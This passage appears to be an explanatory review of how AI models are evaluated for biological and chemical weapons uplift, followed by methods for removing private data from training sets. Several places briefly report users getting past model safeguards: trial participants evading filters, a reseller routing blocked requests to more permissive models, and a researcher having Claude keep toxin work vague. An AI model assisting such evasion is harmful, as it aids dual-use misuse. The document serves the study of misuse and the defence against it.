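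Measured uplift also depends on which tools the group without the model may use. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, count only the improvement over public tools such as a search engine. Comparing against people with no tools would also credit the model with help they could have got from public sources. The word "uplift" is slightly misleading because a model can also make people worse at a task, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as its main label.

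### Written knowledge and hands-on skill

A beginner can read exactly how to measure a tiny volume of liquid with a pipette and still get it wrong. Know-how that is hard to write down is called tacit knowledge, and many people think a lack of it is the main thing that stops amateurs from making biological weapons.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, objects that the term "tacit knowledge" covers very different things. It can mean muscle memory, expert judgement that could be written down but usually isn't, or knowledge that exists only in the way a team works together. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and needs weeks to months to run a whole procedure reliably. They say that diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes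 years of experience.

A text model can plausibly supply some expert judgement but very little manual skill. Written tests don't measure manual skill, so a model's high score doesn't show whether a beginner could do the work with its help.

### Questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge

The easiest way to measure what a model knows is to give it an exam, but an exam on how to build weapons would itself be an information hazard. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which instead tests less dangerous knowledge that tends to go with the dangerous kind. It has 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

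The question writers used three kinds of substitute for the sensitive material:

- Precursors are things a person would have to understand before reaching the dangerous knowledge.
- Neighbours come from the same area of a subject but stay on the safer side of the boundary.
- Components are single parts of something that is dangerous only as a whole.

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled information. The team wanted developers to use the benchmark for unlearning, so they also left out most defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, to avoid removing it from models.

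Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. It is also little evidence that the model would help more than a search engine, because Li and colleagues say that some of the biology topics consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person can easily find online.

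The biology questions have a flaw that makes scores hard to interpret. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and gets a share $g$ of the others right by guessing. Its score is then

$$k + (1-k)g.$$

A score of 60% implies that the model can answer about 47% of the questions without guessing if $g = 0.25$, but only about 26% if it guesses by choosing the longest answer and $g = 0.46$. (This assumes that choosing the longest answer works as well on the questions where the model has to guess as it does on the whole test.) A model with no knowledge of the subject could score 46% this way, which might persuade a developer that a removal method had failed. A method that only broke the model's preference for long answers would lower the score without removing any biology knowledge, and the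 developer might wrongly conclude that it had worked.

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, tests whether a model can give practical help with experiments that have gone wrong, so its questions are closer to what somebody in a laboratory would ask. It is also harder to pass by guessing, because the model has to pick every correct statement from a list and no wrong ones. With five statements there are 32 possible combinations, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities.

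Like WMDP, this test measures how the model performs without a human user. Experts write its questions and know which details to mention, whereas a beginner may describe the problem badly and fail to notice a wrong answer.

### Trials on paper

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested beginners on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten participants without a science background alternated between using models and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had a science or engineering background and could program, usually did one longer task in one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and the models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

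After statistical adjustment, the models raised the share of correct answers from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio:

$$\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

The share of correct answers rose roughly 3.5-fold, which is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models. Experts using the internet scored 22.2%, although they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

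On most of the tests, the best model working alone did better than beginners using models, so the beginners were not getting the full benefit. Models gave no advantage on a long virology task for which everyone received the key research paper, with the group without models scoring 58.2% and the group with them 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because participants didn't have to find the paper themselves. That would fit the idea that much of the uplift on written tasks comes from finding and sorting information, but a missing section in the instructions and some model refusals also affected the task.

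Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models had little difficulty getting past safeguards. They base this on written responses that gave no indication of difficulty, which is weaker evidence than if these participants had all said they had little difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues mention small trials at Anthropic in which beginners planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The models helped them noticeably, which contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025. An earlier trial by the research organisation RAND, which Gupta and colleagues summarise, compared 15 teams and found no significant difference in the quality of their plans, but it used models from the summer of 2023.

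Some newer tests can't measure uplift over public tools. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test in which 20 people had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical virus. Ten used the new Beam model and ten used another model, Kimi K3, so nobody worked with only a search engine. The report says the result was not statistically significant.

### The Active Site trial

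It is much easier to test whether a model helps people plan an experiment than whether it helps them do one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Earlier hands-on trials had ten participants or fewer, or were much shorter.

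Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned 77 to a group that could use AI models and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The first group had access to all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone had received four hours of training in using models before being assigned to a group.

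The participants worked over 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. They knew the goal of each task but received no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

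| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. For the main outcome, the ratio between the groups was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with access to a model greatly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead.

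The trial was inconclusive because so few people succeeded. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. At the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result therefore doesn't prove that models don't help.

Other measurements suggest modest uplift. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step, and this group completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance.

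Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a flask. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

A companion study had asked subject experts and experienced forecasters to predict the result, and on average they expected success rates of 12% and 27%. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat trial found fivefold uplift. This is one of the few attempts to connect a laboratory result to actual danger, but it is a guess by people who had overestimated how much the models would help.

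Real attackers would face obstacles that the trial removed. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and the tasks were separate exercises instead of one continuous project. But the participants couldn't study at home, ask an expert for help or continue after eight weeks. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects, and recommends running one every six months.

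### Chemistry

A virus can multiply once somebody has made a little of it, but a chemical attacker has to produce the whole quantity, which makes materials, equipment and production more important relative to knowledge. Results from biology therefore don't necessarily apply to chemistry, and there is little evidence on chemistry itself. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts 408 chemistry questions in WMDP, compared with about 1,270 in biology. There also seems to be no public laboratory trial in chemistry comparable to Active Site's.

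The best evidence is a study by Gupta and colleagues, a collaboration between Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They recruited 527 non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants in the chemistry part had taken at least one college-level chemistry course but had not completed a degree in it. Each participant wrote a plan for a fictional attacker.

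One group used the internet alone and another used an unreleased AI model from the start. A third group planned with the internet on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if the gain was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. The same measure also had to show such a gain both when people planned from scratch and when they revised.

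| | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Plans without a model / with a model from the start / revised with a model | 92 / 45 / 45 | 90 / 49 / 45 |
| Share of model-assisted plans rated at expert level for instruction | 69% | 19% |
| Experts' estimated chance of delivering the weapon | 11% | 7% |
| Experts' estimated chance of mass casualties | 11% | 2.6% |
| Material uplift | No | No |

The two estimated chances in the table are cautious because the study had technical and operational experts rate the plans separately and used the lower of the two groups' averages. The ratings are all judgements of written plans that nobody tried to carry out.

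In chemistry, the model gave expert-level instruction far more often than in biology, yet it produced no measurable gain in the technical quality of the plans. One explanation is that participants could already find equally good chemistry information with a search engine. The only sign of uplift was in the operational part of the revised plans, which covers matters such as avoiding detection. This is weak evidence because no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from a second day's work. However, the strict definition of material uplift could miss a benefit that was real but uneven.

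Public discussion of chemical risk often relies on AI systems other than chatbots. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese article whose title means "The day AI gives birth to biological weapons", repeats a well-known result in which a drug-discovery model run in reverse took six hours to produce 40,000 molecules predicted to be toxic. The number is alarming, but predicting that a molecule is toxic is far from making it. The result also doesn't measure how much a chatbot helps a beginner. The article adds that quite a few scientists consider current safeguards sufficient.

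### How things stood in late 2026

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic says that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It no longer gives this assurance for its current models. It released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions, and says that other developers have taken similar steps.

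This is a precaution based on uncertainty, and the company doesn't claim to have shown that its models can help build a weapon. Its earlier safeguards mostly aimed to stop beginners from recreating known weapons, while the newer concern is about trained scientists. A trial that Anthropic reported for its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026 partly supports this concern. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average when planning with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, although none of the plans looked fully workable.

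The public evidence on chemistry is less clear. Anthropic's September report has no chemical-weapons section, and Gupta and colleagues tested one model, which the developer changed between the test and its release.

The report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology that could have military uses:

1. A platform that resold access to AI models sent Claude a grant application for making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work would have taken place at a military research institute. Anthropic's filter blocked the request, and the platform's developer later redirected such requests to more permissive models.
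2. A researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. The filters on stronger models confined this work to two weak ones, and Anthropic judged that they gave mainly clerical help.
3. A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system, in about an hour. The filter let it through because the application aimed to weaken a virus.
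4. A researcher in a state-supported programme built a collection of animal venom components and a system for designing new ones, with the stated goal of finding medicines.
5. A researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

Anthropic's filter mostly did not interfere with the work in the last three of the five cases, although the company later banned the accounts. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, is therefore not quite right to describe the company as having blocked "five concerning chats".

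The cases are good evidence that trained scientists want to use these models for sensitive research and will disguise their location or identity to do so. They also show where a filter works and where it fails to separate medical from military research. But they don't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without Claude. A grant application written in an hour may have saved a week of writing without making any experiment possible. Anthropic chose the cases as notable examples, withheld the names and locations, and says it isn't claiming that the scientists intended harm. In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science.

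### Does a lack of knowledge hold people back?

People who think that practical skill is the main barrier can point to the Active Site trial. One group had eight weeks, a working laboratory and the best models of the time without safety filters, but 73 of its 77 participants failed to complete the core tasks. If missing information had been the main obstacle, this group should have done clearly better than the group without models.

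*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looked at what the models had told these participants and reached a different conclusion. One task required choosing the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which is done on a computer and needs no manual skill. The original analysis found that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. But many had asked for several pieces, and their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong assembly method.

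Only 29 people therefore had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had received good advice, about 25 would have succeeded at that rate instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found the right plan may also have been more capable. Seventeen people with a workable plan still failed, so practical skill mattered too. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, which is a good reason not to rely on the 2025 result for current models.

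Jia and colleagues argue that the practical barrier is lower than people assume. They note that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students take part each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. Most of those people had teachers, so the figures are weak evidence about someone working alone. The Active Site trial supports the claim better, because more than half of its internet-only group learned to grow human cells without a teacher. The researchers had expected this to be difficult because people usually learn the skill from a mentor.

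SecureBio staff wrote or co-wrote both of these articles and also worked on the study by Zhang and colleagues, so the case against the skill barrier comes largely from one organisation. It still seems more convincing than the claim that knowledge hardly matters. The degree figures also point to people who already have laboratory skills but lack specialised knowledge, a group that the beginner trials leave out. A model could supply that knowledge, but no public trial has yet tested this in a laboratory.

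The dispute bears on how much removing knowledge from a model could achieve. In 2025, wrong advice about DNA apparently stopped some beginners who might otherwise have succeeded, and a model that lacked the relevant knowledge could hinder them in a similar way. Removing that knowledge would change very little for someone who can't keep cells alive.

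## Removing private data before training

Deleting a phone number from a dataset is far easier than retraining a model that has memorised it. Finding the number is difficult because a training set of trillions of tokens is too large for people to read, so software has to decide what counts as private.

### What public datasets contain

In 2026 the company Truffle Security searched the public datasets on Hugging Face, the website that hosts most open training data, for passwords, access keys and other credentials. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey reports 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. Truffle Security sells this kind of scanning and gains from alarming numbers, but its count is fairly trustworthy because it checked each credential with the service that issued it.

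Fewer than 1% of the datasets contained a working credential, but some of those that did are used to train open language models. The Stack, a collection of public computer code, and its copies contained 51,571 working keys, and the Dolma datasets from the research institute AllenAI contained 28,110. Many of the keys opened nothing of value. The typical MongoDB database that the company could reach held 2.8 megabytes, and names such as "myfirstdatabase" were common. Others were dangerous, including 223 GitHub tokens that let their holder rewrite any code the account could change. Ayrey also mentions a credential that gave access to personal data on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, but gives no details that would let anyone check this.

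Credentials spread because people build new datasets from existing ones. Someone pasted a key into a ChatGPT conversation that was included in a public collection of chat logs, and the key ended up in 1,131 datasets. Removing it from one dataset leaves it in the other 1,130, so the owner has to cancel the key. An earlier search by the same company found nearly 12,000 credentials in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, according to TechRadar's *Private API keys and passwords found in AI training dataset*. The later search covered far more data, so the results of the two searches don't show a trend.

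Personal data is harder to count than working keys. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned pictures from the web. They downloaded a random 0.1% of it, used software to flag likely cases and then looked at the pictures. They found passports, driving licences, birth certificates and credit cards with visible security codes, as well as 168 résumés that they could match to a real person's online profile. That implies between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés in the whole set. The true number is probably higher, because they searched for English keywords and left out anyone without a public profile.

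*DataComp* (2023) includes a warning that sensitive data in the dataset is "highly likely", and the download software blurs faces by default. Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring misses at least 100 million pictures of real faces. The dataset also lists the position of every face the software detected, so anyone can switch off the blurring and extract the faces.

CommonPool contains the web addresses of pictures instead of the pictures, so if an owner takes a picture down, later downloads won't include it. In April 2025, 21.4% of the pictures in the sample could no longer be downloaded. Their captions remained in the list, though, and people had already downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times.

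A developer who merges several public datasets may train on the same key or caption many times without noticing, which makes the model much more likely to memorise it.

### Finding and masking personal details

Scrubbing means finding personal details in text and deleting them or replacing them with a label such as "phone number". The simplest detectors use pattern rules, which look for a fixed form, such as a string with an @ sign in the middle or sixteen digits that pass the checksum for a bank card. Rules are fast enough for very large datasets, but they miss numbers written out in words and may flag an invoice number because it has the right length.

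Because no rule can describe what a name looks like, filters find names with small models called name recognisers, which label words as people, places or organisations. Microsoft's free tool Presidio combines a name recogniser with pattern rules. Newer detectors are language models that also read the surrounding passage. OpenAI has released one called Privacy Filter, which sorts private details into eight categories and is designed to leave public information alone. General chat models can also do the job when instructed to list the personal details in a text.

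Researchers measure a detector by its recall $R$, the share of the personal details that it finds, and its precision $P$, the share of its detections that really are personal details. Low recall leaves private data in the training set, and low precision damages ordinary text. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages. The most sensitive details in the last column include health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

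| Detector | F1 | Recall on the most sensitive details |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER, a flexible name recogniser | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Presidio's result is partly due to the test covering 51 kinds of detail, and a developer could add rules for some of them. Rules would help less with partial mentions, such as a surname with an initial. Presidio found 2% of these, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Even Claude missed 23% of the most sensitive details, which would leave 230,000 in a dataset that contained a million. Running a large chat model over a whole pretraining set would also be very expensive, so developers probably use weaker detectors for most of the work.

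A detector's score depends heavily on the text it is tested on. OpenAI reports an F1 of 0.96 for Privacy Filter on one public benchmark. Uppala (2026) tested the filter on 32 benchmarks in *OpenAI Privacy Filter* and got an F1 of 0.86 on one set of artificial records but only 0.46 on artificial medical text. Its recall on the medical text was 0.82 and its precision 0.32, so about two thirds of its detections counted as wrong. Some of these did find private data but counted as wrong because they didn't start and end at exactly the right character.

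Details with a regular form are much easier to find. In English customer-support messages, Privacy Filter scored 0.98 on email addresses and 0.92 on phone numbers, but 0.39 on names and 0.30 on postal addresses. On names in general reference text, it scored 0.40 in English and about 0.03 in Ukrainian. The English score may be unfairly low because such text mentions many public figures, whose names the filter is supposed to leave in, but that wouldn't explain why the Ukrainian score is so much lower.

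False alarms matter more in training data than in these benchmarks, because most training text contains nothing private. Suppose one document in a thousand contains a private phone number, and a detector finds 90% of those documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million documents, it flags 900 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so about 92% of the flagged documents contain no private phone number. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) therefore compares detectors at a setting where each wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary chat messages.

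Tools that remove private data can also delete harmless text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) measured a precision of about 0.25 on maths tutoring transcripts for Presidio, which mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. About three out of four deletions would have removed text that wasn't private, possibly including the sums. OpenAI's own demonstration of Privacy Filter masks a product's launch date and a project file's number, neither of which is about a person.

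AI companies disclose very little about how they remove personal information from their training data. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has one sentence on the subject, which mentions "advanced data filtering processes" for reducing personal information but doesn't give the method, the kinds of information covered or the share missed. OpenAI has since said that it uses a fine-tuned version of Privacy Filter in its own privacy work, but not whether this includes cleaning training data. Google's *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) says that the team filtered out "certain personal information" but doesn't specify which. Outsiders can test the finished models for leaks, but they can't tell whether a leak came from a poor detector or from a decision to keep that kind of data.

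### How removing one address can expose another

No detector finds every private record, so what happens to the remaining ones matters. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They gave the model 25,000 prompts, collected the addresses it produced, deleted those addresses from the data, and fine-tuned the original model again on what remained.

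When Borkar and colleagues deleted addresses from a model's training data and retrained it, the new model produced addresses that the previous one had not. The same prompts stopped producing new addresses only after four rounds of deletion and retraining. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed others. Because retraining always involves some chance, they trained five more models on the unchanged data for comparison. The models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than any of these five.

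The first model had already nearly memorised the newly exposed addresses, assigning them higher probability than addresses that were never exposed. One likely reason they surfaced is that the researchers used greedy decoding, which gives one answer per prompt. After the most strongly memorised address was removed from the data, a prompt that used to produce it could produce the next most strongly memorised one instead.

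Scrubbing still reduced leaks overall. With random sampling, training on only half of the addresses reduced the number extracted from 283 to 57. But removing one person's address can make another person's more likely to leak. A developer who removes records should therefore repeat the whole extraction test, instead of checking only that the deleted records no longer appear.

Training a model on new email addresses can also make it possible to extract an address it saw earlier that contains the same name. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases. When they removed the later text with matching names and repeated that part of the training, all but 10 of the addresses were no longer extractable. They tested only email addresses in fairly small fine-tuned models, so nobody knows how large these effects are in pretraining or for other kinds of data.

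### Removing repeated text

Deduplication removes repeated text and leaves one copy. Software can find identical documents by computing a short fingerprint for each and looking for matches. Near-identical documents are harder to find because the software has to check which phrases they share.

In 2022, Katherine Lee and others found that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often than models trained on the original data. The same year, Nikhil Kandpal and others found that if a passage occurred ten times in the training data, models generated it roughly a thousand times as often as a passage that occurred once.

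Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested the effect of repetition. They planted the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and varied only the number of copies. They then tried to extract each one by prompting the model with the text before it.

| Copies in the data | Share extracted |
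|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

In this experiment, cutting ten copies to one would have reduced extraction from 90% to nothing. But there is no generally safe number of copies. In a similar test, Gemma 3 1B leaked almost none of the planted details with ten copies but 61.7% of them with 50.

Deduplication finds repeated text, but it can miss a fact repeated in different documents. A choir secretary's phone number might appear on the choir's website, on a concert poster and in the village newsletter. Because the documents differ, a deduplicator keeps all three, and the number appears three times in the training data. Barmina and colleagues found that models can also reproduce passages that occur only once.

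### What differential privacy guarantees

Scrubbing and deduplication work only on text that software can recognise as private or repeated. Differential privacy instead limits how much a model can learn from any one record, whatever the record contains.

Let $D$ be a training set and $D'$ the same set without one record. Let $M$ be the training procedure, which includes random choices, so that training twice on the same data can give different models. $S$ here stands for any set of possible results, for example all the models that would give a stranger the secretary's phone number. The procedure is differentially private if

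$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every such pair of training sets and every $S$, and also with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the privacy budget. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ were both zero, the record would make no difference at all, and neither would any other, so the model could learn nothing. The number $\delta$ (delta) allows for a small probability that the limit set by $\varepsilon$ doesn't hold.

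Ignoring $\delta$, an $\varepsilon$ of 2 means that training on the choir's page can raise the chance of the model giving out the right number by a factor of at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$. If a model trained without the page had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the number, a model trained with it would have at most a 7.4-in-a-million chance of giving it out. This protects hard-to-guess information very well.

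The protection is weaker for something that was fairly likely anyway. If a result has a 20% chance without the record, the inequality allows it to have up to an 89% chance with the record. (This uses the swapped version. The chance of avoiding the result can fall from 80% to no less than 80% divided by 7.4, or about 11%.)

The same calculation limits membership inference. An attacker who starts out thinking it equally likely that a person's record was or wasn't in the data can become at most

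$$\frac{e^2}{1+e^2} \approx 88\%$$

certain that it was. That sounds worrying for a patient of an addiction clinic. But it is an upper limit for any attack, including one by somebody who knows all the other records, and real attacks usually do much worse.

### How DP-SGD works

Developers usually get this guarantee with a method called DP-SGD, a modified form of the ordinary training algorithm. In ordinary training, each example in a batch has a gradient, the change to the weights that would make that example more probable. The computer averages the gradients and shifts the weights accordingly. DP-SGD adds limits and noise:

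1. Pick a random batch of examples.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each example separately.
3. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit $C$, a step called clipping.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to $C$, and divide by the batch size $B$.
5. Shift the weights by the result, and add this step's privacy cost to the running total.

The noisy average is

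$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is bell-shaped random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength.

Clipping keeps any single example from moving the sum by more than $C$, and the noise hides a movement of about that size. Google's VaultGemma, for example, used batches of about 518,000 sequences and a $\sigma$ of 0.61, so the noise in any one direction was typically 0.61 times the most that one sequence could contribute. This noise can obscure a single phone number, but it hardly affects a pattern that pushes thousands of gradients in the same direction.

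Each training step reveals a little about the data, so the developer has to track the total across the run. Choosing batches at random lowers this total, because an attacker doesn't know which steps used a particular record. Training has to stop when the total reaches the privacy budget.

Noor and colleagues tested whether clipping alone would be enough. They fine-tuned four small models with 1 to 50 copies of planted email addresses and phone numbers, normally, with clipping, and with both clipping and noise at $\varepsilon = 5$. The last two columns show the models' accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

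| Model | Copies at which half were extracted, normal training | The same with clipping only | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached | Not reached | 54.1% | 32.4% |

With clipping and noise, none of the models leaked any of the planted details, even with 50 copies. Clipping alone delayed the leaks in two models, but with 50 copies it made Gemma 3 leak more (83.3% instead of 61.7%).

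VaultGemma lost so much accuracy that its score of 32.4% is no better than guessing on a test with three possible answers. A model that learns little from its data also leaks little, which explains some of the good privacy result. But the larger Gemma 2 also leaked nothing and lost much less accuracy, so a failure to learn can't explain the whole result.

### Why repeated facts get less protection

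The guarantee covers one record, and a fact can appear in many. Suppose the secretary's number occurs in $k$ records. To compare training with and without the number, one has to remove those records one at a time, and each removal can change the probability by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Leaving out $\delta$, which also grows, the result is

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D^{(k)}) \in S],$$

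where $D^{(k)}$ is the training set without all $k$ records. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the factor is 7.4 for one record, about 403 for three and about 1.2 million for seven. In the earlier example, the chance of a one-in-a-million guess could then rise to certainty without breaking the guarantee.

VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and colleagues say that a document could enter the training data up to seven times, with each copy counting separately. A long document may also fill several sequences. Deduplication therefore makes differential privacy stronger. To protect people instead of passages, a developer has to group all the text about each person, which is hardly possible on the open web.

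Actual leaks can be much rarer than the formula permits. For the details that Noor and colleagues planted 50 times, the factor at $\varepsilon = 5$ is $e^{250}$, a number with 109 digits, so the guarantee gave no meaningful protection. None of these details leaked, but the researchers tried only the most probable answer and ten random ones for each, and a more determined attacker might recover some.

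Differential privacy gives little protection to information repeated across many records, but a model needs this weakness to be useful. The model can learn that Paris is the capital of France because many records mention it, while the noise added during training hides a phone number that appears on one web page. A widely posted secret therefore gets no more protection than a well-known fact.

### VaultGemma and the cost in quality

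Google released VaultGemma in 2025 as the largest open-weight language model that had used differential privacy throughout training. It has a billion weights, and its privacy guarantee has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of about one in nine billion. Its 13 trillion training tokens make nearly 13 billion sequences, so a procedure that published one of them at random would have a $\delta$ of one in 13 billion and would satisfy the same guarantee. DP-SGD, the training method, doesn't fail in this way, so a leak isn't likely, but the formal guarantee should be interpreted with care.

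Sinha and colleagues ran the prefix test on VaultGemma with about a million training passages, using prefixes and suffixes of 50 tokens. The model produced no exact or nearly exact copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model had produced some. Because the test used long passages, it gives weaker evidence about short strings such as phone numbers.

They also compared its scores with those of an ordinary model of the same size and of GPT-2, which dates from 2019:

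| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models of the quality that ordinary training produced about five years earlier. Gemma 3 has a newer design, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap between it and the privately trained model. The loss is largest on general knowledge, which fits how DP-SGD works, because a trivia answer may appear in only a few documents.

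In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied what a differentially private model does when it hasn't learned a fact. They had several models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before the Wikipedia articles in the test were written. VaultGemma made up facts it had failed to learn instead of leaving them out, which is a serious defect in a model meant for hospitals.

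They also taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, to find out how often a fact has to occur for the model to learn it. With a privacy budget of 13 or less, the model learned none of them, even when each fact appeared 900 times during training. This result overstates the problem for large models, since VaultGemma learned many facts with a much smaller budget. Its very large batches averaged out most of the noise, which isn't possible with a few thousand examples.

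VaultGemma seems to have no larger successor. Ramesh and colleagues, in September 2026, and Noor and colleagues, in November, still used it as their example of private pretraining.

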